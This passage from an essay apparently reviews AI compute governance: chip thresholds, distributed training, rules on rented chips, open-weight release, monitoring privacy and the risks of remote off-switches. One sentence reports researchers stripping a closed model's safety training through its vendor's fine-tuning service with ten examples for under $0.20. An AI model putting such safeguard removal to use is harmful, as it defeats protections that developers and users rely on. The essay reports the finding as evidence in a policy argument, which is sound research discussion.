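Better algorithms may make controls on chips less useful over time. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of this, but the computing needed for a given level of ability also falls every year. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most computing, so new abilities should appear first at a few large developers that regulators can watch. That would leave time, for example, to use the best models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That time may be short, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

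Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between its sites only once every 38 minutes. It learned from a trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the computing at California's threshold. This shows that the method works, but not that it can produce a leading model. If it does improve, rules that count the computing at each site will miss more, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips already has this weakness. A registry of chips would still work, because it records who owns them wherever they are. Ansari cites a more sweeping argument, by Milton Mueller, that controlling AI in this way would mean controlling all distributed computing. That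 would be true if people could train leading models on ordinary home computers. As long as they need AI chips, governments can watch those and leave other computers alone.

Training thresholds also miss the growing amount of computing that developers use after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari finds that researchers have proposed almost nothing to govern this. Running models also takes chips, so a limit on how many chips someone has covers both training and use. BIS's threshold for rented chips works this way. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training that modifies an existing model. A government worried about millions of AI agents working at once should probably pay more attention to who holds the chips than to how much computing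 went into the model.

Released weights are harder to control, since anyone who downloads a model can avoid the cost of training it. Gomes argues that restricting open models would make matters worse because users would turn to suppliers that nobody supervises. Without open models, many countries have no way to run advanced AI themselves. A 2024 count he cites found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, with AI chips available in 30 of them. He would rather allow wide release and build the safeguards into the chips.

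His evidence that restriction pushes risk elsewhere is mostly indirect. In one survey he cites, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employer's rules, but it doesn't show that a country would be less safe if developers released fewer models. His own solution would also miss small models, because they run on home computers that would not have the safeguards. He is right, though, that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In another study he cites, researchers weakened the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

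Chip controls can affect a model mainly before its weights are published. For example, a government could require developers to test any model above a certain compute threshold before releasing it.

Monitoring also threatens privacy. Computing records can reveal trade secrets, and a government that collects them becomes a target for spies. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI demanded help to open a suspect's iPhone. Sastry and colleagues answer that a high threshold would affect only very large companies, and that regulators need figures such as chip-hours rather than the data itself. Under their assumptions about speed and price, renting enough H100s for 10^26 operations would have cost about $500 million in 2024. This reply weakens as the threshold falls. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $400,000, so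 their limit would affect many university laboratories.

Whoever controls computing power could also abuse it. Large AI companies might persuade a regulator to keep out their competitors, and an authoritarian government might deny computing to its critics. The danger is greatest with off-switches, because whichever government controlled them could threaten other countries' hospitals and banks as well as their AI laboratories. Some researchers therefore want to require several governments to approve each use, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues warn that this would give every participant a veto, which could block useful work. They also recommend court review, public reports and regular reconsideration of each control.

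Such safeguards are easier to provide for reporting than for remote control. If a government misuses reports to harm a company or reveal its secrets, a court may be able to limit the damage. But a government that misuses an off-switch can stop a data center before anyone gets to court.
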